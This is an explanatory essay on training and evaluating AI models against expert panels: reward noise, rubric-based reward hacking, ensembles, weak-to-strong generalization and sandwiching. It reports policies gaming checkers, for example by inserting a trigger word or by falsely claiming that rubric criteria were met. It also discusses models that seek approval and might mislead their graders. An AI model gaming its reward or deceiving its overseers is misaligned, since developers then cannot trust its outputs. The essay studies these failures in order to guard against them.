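| 10,000 | 3.20 | −0.75 |

The trick seldom appears among ten answers, so it hardly matters there. When there are 1,000 answers to choose from, the chosen one is slightly worse than one picked at random. Pooling a hundred experts would not change this if they all believed the citation.

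### Random errors and errors a policy can learn to trigger

Experiments with deliberately faulty rewards show the same contrast. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a checker that makes random errors, using a single number:

J = 1 − share of bad answers accepted − share of good answers rejected

The policy still learns when J is positive, at a rate roughly proportional to J. It learns nothing when J is zero and learns to give bad answers when J is negative. A physician who judges both good and bad answers correctly 70% of the time has a J of 0.4. The majority vote of five such physicians has a J of 0.67 if they err independently. Pooling their judgements would speed up learning by a factor of about 1.7 but would take five times as much expert time.

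Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of random reward errors on short programming problems, where running the code gives a nearly perfect reward for comparison. They chose groups of answers at random and reversed every test result in those groups. Reversing 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. The uncertainty is larger than these losses. At 20%, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

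This is partly because reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. With 20% of groups reversed, the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of the correct one and still points in the right direction. Reversing the results of individual answers did more harm. Doing so for 10% of answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though that figure comes from only two runs.

The researchers also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each score came from a single run, and the checkers differed in both how often they erred and the kind of errors they made. The random errors were also new each time the policy attempted a problem, so the experiment is weak evidence about a grader or panel that makes the same mistake every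 time.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the opposite view, partly because errors in real labels are often systematic. Separating the kinds of error makes the two positions easier to reconcile, as Gupta and Joshi argue. They describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to include the word, and its true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a different trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it, because the gain in reward was too small.

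That last result suggests that a pool of graders can partly protect against tricks that fool only some of them. If a trick fools one of five graders, it adds at most a fifth of a point to a mean reward that runs from 0 to 1, and other improvements may raise the reward more. Pooling gives no protection against a trick that fools all five. Even the partial protection can fail under group relative policy optimisation, which magnifies small differences in reward between otherwise equal answers.

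### When the rubric score rises and the answers get worse

Rubrics give the policy many small criteria to meet, and some are easier to appear to meet than to actually meet. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes answers that satisfy a criterion's wording while violating its meaning. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the explanation the prompt asked for. After 600 steps, every answer got full marks in 41.2% of the groups of eight, so the rubric could no longer rank the answers within those groups.

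In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a rising score reflects real improvement. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading language models from different companies served as a reference panel and supplied none of the reward. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the share, by rubric weight, of the criteria newly marked as met by the grader that all three reference models rejected.

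| Grader used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak grader, the reference panel unanimously rejected most of the newly credited criteria. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score was still improving at the end of training.

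The graders made three kinds of mistake, about equally often. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred statements that the answers never made, or accepted text that was on the right topic but made a different point. As an example of the first kind, a grader might credit an answer about the headache with "advises against ibuprofen and explains why" when the answer gives no reason. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions. Combining the two might therefore leave many errors in place, although graders can make the same kinds of mistake on different answers.

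After medical training with the stronger grader, the three reference models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric. When they judged without it, they preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something, so the policy gained reward by adding material and lost little for adding errors. A larger pool of graders would apply the rubric more consistently but would not correct this imbalance.

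The reference panel consisted of models, not physicians or scientists, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy per configuration. They did, however, find a warning sign that requires no panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable those answers were without the rubric. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the reference panel's highest score, while the weak grader's reward kept rising until the end or nearly so. A developer could use such a measure to decide when to consult the experts again.

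### What disagreement among reward models reveals

Another defence is to train an ensemble of reward models, for example on the same comparisons but from different random starting points. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles among the usual remedies for over-optimisation. The models should give similar scores when the experts' judgements determine how good an answer is, but when an answer is unlike anything the experts judged, the models have to extrapolate and may do so differently.

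A developer can use that spread to make the reward more conservative. Suppose five reward models score one answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, and another 0.7 each time. Both means are 0.7, so averaging would treat the answers alike. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, would favour the answer with consistent scores. However, either method can also lower the reward for a novel and excellent answer because the models' scores for it vary.

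Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble means something different from disagreement among the physicians on a panel. If the five physicians split three to two on many similar answers, every reward model may learn to predict a 60% preference, and the models will then agree almost perfectly even though the physicians disagree. The models may also disagree about an answer that all five physicians would immediately reject, because the training data contained no similar answer.

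Agreement between reward models also doesn't show that they are right. If the experts tended to choose the longer answer, each model can learn to reward length, whatever its random seed. Gao and colleagues, who used one reward model to stand in for people, warn that correlation between reward models may also limit how well their results apply elsewhere.

In Ye and Benton's study, the proxy reward combined three grading prompts and averaged several gradings of each answer, but the policy still over-optimised it. All the gradings came from one underlying model, so repeating them could reduce the model's inconsistency but not the errors it makes consistently. New judgements from outside the ensemble can reduce those errors.

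### Stopping to ask the expert again

Ye and Benton built their training around that idea. The policy trains against a proxy for the expert until its answers stop improving by the expert's standards. Training then pauses while the expert writes feedback on new answers and the developer updates the proxy. The "expert" was one stronger language model rather than a person or a panel, so the study measures how well a proxy can copy a single judge.

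In the first task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the best first experiment to run on a proposal for AI alignment research, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Both experts wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. The proxy was based on the same model as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert.

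To set a ceiling, the researchers trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They reported every other result as a share of that gain. The simplest baseline gave the weak proxy the expert's grading instructions and stopped training once the expert's scores began to fall. Another baseline used feedback to improve the policy's prompt without training the policy.

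| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompt for the policy, no training | 0% | 25% |
| Weak proxy with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with a rubric updated from feedback | Up to 35%, about 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, about 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on written feedback | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer; 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

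The savings are relative to training on the expert's scores throughout. In the rubric version, the stronger model compared ten of the expert's gradings with the proxy's gradings of the same answers, then wrote a rubric to bring the proxy closer to the expert. The researchers chose the proxy's three prompts from 20 candidates for stories and 10 for research plans. Every 50 training steps, they asked for 100 new expert judgements to check whether quality had started to fall.

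The expert mostly chose between prompts and checked for over-optimisation, and did very little work on the rubrics. The story run used about 3,000 expert judgements. At ten minutes each, these would take a human expert 500 hours. A panel of five judging every story would take 2,500 hours in total.

Updating the rubric helped less than readers may infer from the table. On both tasks, nearly all the improvement came before or just after the first update. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the plain grading instructions, which recovered 39% of the gain. Haiku 4.5 was already a fairly good judge of these plans, so a rubric had less to add.

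Fine-tuning changes the proxy's parameters instead of its instructions. The researchers trained the proxy to reproduce the expert's written gradings, starting with between 3,000 and 20,000 of them and adding half as many at each update. A small first batch made the story proxy agree with the expert less than before, so this method needs a large first batch. Training on the written critique alone worked as well as training on the critique and the score together. This matters for human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a research plan than to decide whether it deserves 62 or 67.

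A proxy trained to predict only the expert's score, without critiques, did much worse. It had as much training data as the largest fine-tuned version, but it led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update. A low score could reflect a story's plot, its style or a contradiction on the last page, and the number alone does not indicate which. But the other proxies were trained on critiques and also reasoned in writing before scoring, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the critiques.

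Fresh feedback seems to have improved the proxies. When the researchers restarted training from the original policy, the second- and third-round proxies recovered the whole gain, but the first-round proxy, which was trained only on the original policy's stories, did not. The later proxies were also trained on more data in total, which may explain part of the difference.

These results come from one or two runs per method on two tasks. A single model's scores vary (by four to five points when Claude Opus 4.1 regraded the same story), but averaging would remove most of that variation. A panel whose members want different things would give a proxy contradictory critiques, and the study does not establish how the proxy would learn from them.

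### Which answers the experts should read

Expert judgements might improve a proxy more if they covered the answers that are hardest for it to grade. Ye and Benton tested this by choosing examples for the grading prompt from a pool of about 100 answers in three ways: at random, by how much the proxy's repeated scores varied, and by how much the proxy and expert differed. The method made no difference to how well the proxy then matched the expert. Two prompts that the stronger model wrote from the same examples differed more in this respect than the three methods did on average.

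A study of classroom talk is more encouraging. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with two experienced mathematics educators who had spent six months developing a codebook, a set of written rules for sorting tutors' remarks into 30 categories. The researchers had six language models from different companies apply the earliest version of the codebook to 6,595 new remarks. Each educator then labelled 60 remarks on which the models disagreed and explained every decision, which took under three hours. A language model used these explanations to rewrite the codebook.

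| Codebook the models followed | Accuracy against the educators' labels |
|---|---|
| Earliest version | 53.4% |
| Educators checked a model's proposed changes | 52.0–53.7% |
| Educators answered a model's questions | 55.2–60.5% |
| Educators labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 64.9% |
| Educators' own version after six months | 57.8% |

The gain was largest in the categories on which the models had disagreed most. But no group of educators labelled randomly chosen remarks, so the study cannot separate the effect of targeting from that of the explanations. The two versions in which educators checked proposed changes also drew on disputed cases but produced almost no gain. By the time of the experiment, the educators had six months of experience that the earliest codebook did not reflect, so a newly recruited panel might need far longer than three hours.

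The two studies may therefore not conflict, since only Ye and Benton compared targeting with random choice. If the results do differ, the tasks could explain why. A disputed remark often points to a missing rule, such as how to tell a hint from an explanation, and one expert's decision can settle hundreds of similar cases. When a grader's scores for a story vary widely, there may be no single feature of the story that explains the variation, so the grader learns little from reading it that applies to the next one.

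He and colleagues also had more examples to choose from. They selected 120 remarks from thousands to cover many pairs of competing categories, while Ye and Benton selected a handful of examples from about 100. Disagreement among models from six companies may also be more informative than disagreement among one model's own answers. In an earlier test, He and colleagues found that models from the same company gave much more similar labels.

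For the headache rubric, this suggests sending disputes to the panel when they could lead to a new rule. If graders disagree over whether "seek medical advice soon" meets the criterion "tells the patient to see a doctor today", one decision applies to every later rollout. If they disagree over whether an answer is reassuring enough, a physician's verdict may apply only to that answer. As with adjudication, the panel should also read some randomly chosen answers, in case a trick has fooled every grader.

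### More experts per answer or more rounds of feedback

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between asking several experts about each answer and asking one expert about more answers, spread over more rounds. Suppose she can afford 100 judgements to check whether quality has fallen. The answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, and an expert's scores vary around it by 4.5 points. The estimated average has a standard error of 1.1 points if one expert reads each of 100 answers, compared with 2.3 points if five experts read each of 20. Reading more answers gives a more precise estimate because quality varies more between answers than scores vary between experts.

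The same reasoning applies to training a proxy. The proxy learns from thousands of judgements, so independent mistakes partly cancel out across answers even if only one expert judges each answer. The developer should rotate the experts, or the proxy will learn one person's habits.

Collecting judgements in more rounds addresses a problem that a larger panel cannot, which is that the policy has changed since the experts judged its outputs. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that if k rounds, each with a new reward model, together cover the distance d, the final gold score is β × d × ln k higher than after a single round covering the same distance. At the distance where a single round would have peaked, two rounds would give a score 69% higher. This assumes that every round's reward model is as good as the first, which a fixed budget may not allow. With 4,000 comparisons in total,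 eight separate rounds would have 500 each, well below the 2,000 or so that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to learn anything useful. Adding each round's judgements to the earlier ones gives later reward models more than 500 comparisons to train on.

According to the same analysis, extra rounds do not reduce the loss from ordinary noise in the reward. When experts often contradict themselves, the developer needs to collect more judgements per round before adding rounds.

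Paying several experts to judge each answer is still worthwhile on a smaller sample. The developer needs to know whether experts disagree before she decides what to reward, and she can't learn that from one expert. Five experts are also more likely than one to include a physician who notices that a cited guideline does not exist. Pooling would hide that physician's objection, so the panel should write down its reasons and the developer should check factual objections first.

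On this evidence, a sensible default is to collect new answers from the current policy in every round, have one expert judge most of them, and have the whole panel judge a random sample. But if all five physicians believe the invented guideline is real, neither a new round nor another reader with the same training will correct the reward.

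## When most of the panel is wrong

A model can become more accurate than the experts who trained it if their mistakes are scattered, because these partly cancel out over thousands of judgements. It is harder for the model to learn the right answer when most of the experts make the same mistake, such as when all five physicians believe that an invented guideline is real.

### The argument from shared error

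The pessimistic argument has three premises:

- The reward is the panel's approval, or a proxy's prediction of it.
- On some questions, most of the panel approves of a wrong answer.
- Training makes whatever earns the reward more probable.

If all three hold, training teaches the model the panel's errors, and a longer search only turns up more answers that fool everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity, gave an example in a comment on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, a post by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer. Suppose that in 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy expected human-level AI around 2050, and wanted an AI that would honestly say whether this forecast rested on social conformity. It can train the AI only on its own material. Whenever it holds an essay contest about its mistakes, the judges give the prize to a reassuring essay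 that says the risk is even smaller than the foundation thinks. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could use those judges' approval to train an AI with better views than theirs. He thinks his own institute, MIRI, would face the same problem. In his view, training works when people can verify a solution, but otherwise it rewards answers that exploit flaws in their checking.

Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023, and one of the winning essays was *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. In a reply under *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the foundation explained that the judges wanted the best challenges to their own view, so it was unsurprising that the winners worried less about AI than they did. The essays had not changed the judges' minds much. The contest is therefore poor evidence that judges reward reassurance. But a reward model trained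 only on the list of winners would learn to score essays sceptical of AI risk highly, whether the judges believed them or merely found them challenging.

A policy trained on the panel's approval may not learn the panel's mistakes, because two rules fit most of the rewards. If the panel is wrong on 5% of questions, a policy that always tells the truth earns approval on 95% of them, and one that predicts the panel's judgement earns it on every question. Training favours predicting the panel, but only because of the 5% the panel gets wrong, and the truth may be easier to learn than those mistakes.

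### Learning the truth from weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with models in place of people. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how far the larger model, the student, got beyond its supervisor:

share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

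The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, then the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a far weaker model, at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that strengthened GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues suggest this happens because the large model already has much of the knowledge it needs, so the labels only have to show it which task to perform.

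The results were much worse for reward modelling, the task closest to pooling experts' judgements. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap in predicting which chatbot answers people preferred. The researchers did not train a policy with these reward models.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap in reward modelling and 15 points more on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping among the usual explanations for a student's success, along with greater capacity and stronger constraints on how closely it fits the labels.

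Whether a model learns a panel's shared errors depends on how easy they are to imitate. In early experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models did better when their supervisor's errors were hard to imitate. A physician's false belief may be easy to imitate, because language models are trained on a great deal of physicians' writing. The researchers warn that future models may copy human errors more easily than the student models copied a small model's errors.

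They also warn that their student models had already been trained on human-level answers to such tasks, which would not exist for questions beyond human ability. This second difference is partly helpful for a medical panel. If specialists have published the correct rule, the policy may have been trained on it, and judgements from less informed physicians might still elicit it.

Later methods rely more explicitly on what the student has learned. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to select which weak labels to trust. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) reports consistent gains from retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. Both share a weakness with RE-PO, which counts the policy as an extra member of the panel. If the model learned the same outdated rule as the physicians, it will assign high confidence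 to their wrong answers.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues nearly closed the gap on one set of chatbot preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of it. Nine AI agents then searched for better methods and recovered 97% within five days. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that used those labels to calculate and return the share of the gap recovered. The correct labels therefore guided the choice of method, and a developer whose panel is wrong would not have this feedback.

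Both models in that experiment were also small. The researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's training system, but the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they drew out the larger model's preferences badly, and do not conclude that the method cannot work at that scale.

### Recognising a better argument

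Experts can often recognise a good argument they could not have produced. If the policy outputs a note that the cited guideline is missing from the medical society's index, the five physicians can check this in a minute and stop approving answers that rely on it.

In a second post, *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer summarises doubts that Yudkowsky and the researcher John Wentworth have raised about relying on AI for alignment research. One is that judging research may be only slightly easier than producing it. For example, in 2021 people were confused about whether Yudkowsky or the AI researcher Paul Christiano was right about how suddenly AI would advance. On this view, AI systems will likewise make reasonable points about their research, and people will have no idea whether they are correct. Clymer does not think this will necessarily be a problem.

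The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the problem in an essay on automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. He distinguishes kinds of work by how people can evaluate them.

| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a metric | They see whether the number goes up | Predicting text with fewer errors |
| Empirical science | They run experiments and test predictions, sometimes with formal methods | Biology, and much alignment research |
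| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Philosophy, futurism, and some alignment research |

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating empirical science but a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, where disagreements last. Experts also disagree about which alignment research is good, so he asks who would decide what counts as expert level. A developer assembling a panel has to answer that question before collecting any judgements. If most of the panel is wrong, a different choice of members could have produced a majority that was right.

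AI systems can help the judges, for example by breaking a question into smaller ones or by debating it in front of them. Carlsmith doubts that this is always enough. He thinks a giant team of average online gig workers would be bad at evaluating new research in string theory, even with both kinds of help. He only wants AI systems that match the best human researchers, whose work other researchers already judge. But people who judge a colleague's work usually also have good evidence that the colleague is trying to get it right, and they may have no such evidence about a model trained to win approval.

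Help from a persuasive model can also make a good panel worse. Suppose the panel is wrong on 10% of questions and the model learns to argue against the panel's view every time. If its arguments overturn 60% of the wrong verdicts and 20% of the right ones, then for every 100 questions the panel corrects 6 wrong verdicts and abandons 18 right ones. A developer can measure both rates by showing experts equally well-written true and false objections on questions with known answers.

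This reply to the pessimistic argument is therefore convincing for errors that experts can check against evidence, such as the invented guideline, but much less so for research plans whose merits nobody can test for years. To address this, Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first and using it to find out which methods of helping human judges are effective.

### Training for truth-seeking

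Clymer proposes rewarding an AI system for how it reaches its conclusions instead of for the conclusions themselves. In what he calls "training for truth-seeking", graders score whether the system changes its view sensibly as it finds evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They avoid questions on which they have strong opinions. Clymer suggests asking how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, for example, but not whether guns should be legal. The developer trains several such systems under slightly different conditions, has them research and debate an important question, and pools their answers.

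Here the developer uses known answers only to check the systems, not to reward them. For example, the developer might leave everything written after 2020 out of the training data, then test whether the systems forecast later events better than people do and whether they rediscover later scientific results.

That check is most informative on questions that experts got wrong at the time. Suppose a panel's majority was right on 160 of 200 questions whose answers are now known. A model that copies the majority also scores 160 and gets the other 40 wrong. A model that gets 155 of those 160 right, plus 15 of the other 40, scores 170. Its total is only 10 higher, but it has done more than learn the panel's opinions, because the majority got those 15 questions wrong.

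A developer could also reward a model for matching known answers, as in mathematics, and then apply it to questions without known answers. A commenter on Clymer's first post asked why anyone should trust a model trained on easily verified tasks with tasks that nobody can verify. Clymer replied that he would trust the model to do about as well as people who had much more time to think, provided it is not deceiving its developers, looks competent and stays that way without human supervision.

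Clymer's proposal for truth-seeking also depends on honesty. He acknowledges that a system that seeks human approval might discover the truth and then report whatever its graders like to hear, because it was trained to make its reasoning look reasonable to people. Another commenter argued that unless developers severely restricted a model's knowledge, it could distinguish original research from questions that people know how to evaluate. It could then do well on every check and still mislead people elsewhere.

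The graders can pass on a shared error even when the model is honest. Physicians who believe in the invented guideline may think a model that ignores it is reasoning badly. Using questions that graders have no strong opinions about reduces this risk, but the graders still decide which evidence deserves attention.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Some methods try to find the right answer when only a minority of the panel knows it. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy described one in *Nature*. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the other experts will vote. The method picks the answer that gets more votes than the experts predicted on average. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outvoted, so "no" gets more votes than people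 predicted.

Suppose a large panel of physicians judges whether a guideline is genuine. If it is, 95% say so. If it is fake, 70% still say it is genuine and 30% notice something odd. The physicians know these percentages and, before they read the answer, consider the two possibilities equally likely.

A physician who notices nothing odd should put the chance that the guideline is genuine at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70), or 57.6%. She therefore expects 0.576 × 95% + 0.424 × 70% = 84.4% of the panel to call it genuine. A physician who does notice something odd puts the chance at 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30), or 14.3%, and expects 73.6% of the panel to call it genuine.

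| | Guideline is genuine | Guideline is invented |
|---|---|---|
| Share who call it genuine | 95% | 70% |
| Average prediction of that share | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| Majority verdict | Genuine | Genuine |
| Surprisingly popular verdict | Genuine | Invented |

The method works here because every prediction is a mixture of 95% and 70%, so the average prediction lies between them. The actual vote is above the average prediction if the guideline is genuine and below it if the guideline is invented. This method can work on a single question, whereas the Dawid–Skene algorithm needs votes on many items and gives less weight to people who often dissent.

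With a panel of five, the method amounts to rejecting a guideline if even one physician objects. This correctly rejects 83% of invented guidelines but also wrongly rejects 23% of genuine ones. A majority vote accepts almost all the genuine guidelines but rejects only 16% of the invented ones.

The calculation assumes that the question has a correct answer, that experts report honestly, and that they know how the votes would divide in each case. The last assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose 10% of physicians believe in a discredited treatment and correctly predict that 90% of the panel will reject it, while everyone else predicts that 98% will. The average predicted support is then 2.8%, but actual support is 10%, so the method selects the discredited treatment as the surprisingly popular answer. The method also cannot help if the invented guideline fools everyone, because nobody then votes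 for the correct answer.

### Reading the answers instead of counting them

A majority vote ignores the reasons behind each answer. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model called AggLM to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem and write a final one. The eight solutions came from a language model, not from human experts. AggLM could choose one of them, correct a mistake or combine parts of several. The researchers used group relative policy optimisation on about 40,000 problems, with a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the known solution and 0 otherwise.

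Researchers tested AggLM on four sets of 30 problems from two American contests, AIME and HMMT. A small model wrote the solutions, and AggLM was a trained version of that model.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Majority vote of eight | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Untrained model combines eight | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
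| AggLM combines eight | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| At least one of eight is right | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

AggLM beat the majority vote by 2.8 to 5.4 percentage points. Most of this gain came from training, since the same model without that training did no better than a majority vote on the AIME problems. AggLM improved much more when Zhao and colleagues included some sets of solutions in which the most common answer was right than when they trained it only on sets in which that answer was wrong.

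The gains were largest when the eight solutions gave many different answers and smallest when most of them agreed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that such a model could overrule a panel in which four of five experts make the same mistake. It also depended on knowing the correct answers. A medical version might train on physicians' written reasons in old cases where the eventual diagnosis is known, then combine reasons in new cases. It could learn to recognise a sound objection from a single physician, provided the old cases include some in which the majority was wrong.

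### Testing against a stronger group

A developer using any of these methods needs to know whether it makes the model better than its judges. Burns and colleagues trace one design for testing this, called sandwiching, to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The developer picks a task on which the model knows more than one group of people but less than another. The less knowledgeable group supplies the training signal, using whatever methods and AI assistance the developer wants to test. The more knowledgeable group, which takes no part in training, then judges the result.

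For questions about blood thinners, general physicians might be the weaker group and blood specialists the stronger one. Suppose the specialists accept 60% of a model's answers if it was trained on the physicians' unaided judgements, 72% if the physicians had AI assistance, and 80% if it was trained on the judgements of other specialists. The assistance would then have closed 12 points of the 20-point gap between the two groups.

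The assisted training must not include any data from the specialists. Otherwise, the developer cannot tell whether the method worked or the specialists taught the model. The specialists' knowledge can also leak in through the choice of method. If the developer tries ten kinds of assistance and keeps the one that the specialists score highest, she needs new specialists for the final test. The AI agents' score of 97% needs caution for the same reason.

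Where specialists are scarce, a developer can create a weaker group by giving some experts too little time or withholding facts from them. This is cheaper, but hurried physicians make more careless mistakes, which differ from a false belief shared by a whole profession. A test of shared error should include questions that general physicians tend to get wrong and where specialists have good evidence for a different answer.

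Medicine suits this design because doctors mostly agree on what evidence settles a question, but in a dispute over values, calling one group "stronger" already takes a side. The design also requires someone who knows better than the judges. When the best specialists make the same error as the judges, a developer can only check whether a method worked for several weaker groups and extrapolate from those results, or wait until it becomes clear who was right.

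## How to evaluate a model against a panel of experts

Any evaluation of a trained model, like sandwiching, needs judges who took no part in the training. The developer must also decide who sits on the panel, what its members know about each answer, how they record their judgements, how many of them read each answer, and what to do when they disagree about which answer is right.

### Who sits on the panel

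Physicians differ widely in experience. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, compared two independent groups of physicians on a Chinese medical test that has 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. Of the 90 physicians in the first group, 80 were residents, who are still training in a specialty. All 45 in the second group were attending physicians or more senior. The second group was only slightly more lenient, marking 54.3% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% for the first.

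The groups differed more on individual criteria. Both judged answers from the same 11 models to the same 250 cases, which makes 82,500 decisions per group. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages two figures, one for "met" and one for "not met". The first is

F1 for "met" = 2 × (criteria both groups call met) ÷ (criteria group 1 calls met + criteria group 2 calls met)

Macro-F1 averaged 0.772 across the models. Macro-F1 nearly equals raw agreement when about half of all criteria are met, so the groups agreed on roughly 77% of decisions.

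Agreement ranged from 0.706 on answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 on answers by DeepSeek V3.2. Zheng and colleagues note that the difficult answers were often plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. However, different physicians judged different models, so some of this variation may come from differences between the physicians. Either way, developers should measure agreement again for each new model.

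### Blind comparisons

Judges may mark an answer up or down because they know which model wrote it. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) removed the models' names and shuffled the answers. They recruited 47 people with European business experience, who wrote 413 questions about decisions such as a restructuring that needs a works council's consent. Six models answered each question, and two of the 47 people judged each answer. The judging took more than 4,000 hours, or about five hours for one person to judge all six answers to a question.

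For 33 of the questions, the person who wrote the question also wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts judged it blind alongside the models' answers. They ranked the human answer first 74% of the time.

Removing the author's name from an answer may not hide who wrote it, because style and length can reveal the source. After each judge scores an answer, the developer can ask them to guess who wrote it, and report how often the guesses were right.

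GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI introduced in 2025, also uses blind comparisons. People who work in an occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's and choose the better one. GDPval's best-known figure counts ties as wins, which can mislead readers. A model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 25% and loses 45% would score 55%, although the judges preferred the human's work more often than the model's.

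### Scores, checklists and rankings

EuroExec's judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules. They also checked each answer against 5 to 10 requirements that the question's author had written, and ranked all the answers. Arnal and colleagues count a question as solved if the answer's mean score is at least 3 and it meets at least 60% of the requirements.

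| Model | Questions solved | Ranked first | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 49.5% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 22.5% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 9.4% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 5.0% | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 5.7% | 37.8% |

GPT-5.5 solved nearly as many questions as Fable 5 but came first less than half as often. The number of first places depends on which other models compete, so GPT-5.5 would come first on many more questions if Fable 5 dropped out, even without improving. The share of questions solved doesn't depend on the other models, but it does depend on the pass mark the developer chooses. The two leading models met 62% and 58% of requirements on average, so moving the 60% pass mark slightly could change their results noticeably.

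The checklist gave the most consistent results between judges. Arnal and colleagues measured agreement between two judges' rankings of the models using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ordered the same way minus the share ordered oppositely. It was 0.34 for direct rankings and 0.43 for rankings based on the checklist. If we ignore ties, two judges ordered about 67% of pairs the same way with direct rankings and about 72% with the checklist. The checklist is more consistent partly because its criteria are fixed in advance, but this means it can miss strengths or faults that its author did not think of, which is a reason to collect an overall preference as well.

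### HealthBench

Five hours of reading per question is too expensive for a test developers want to repeat with every new model. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, instead uses experts mainly to write the criteria. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation.

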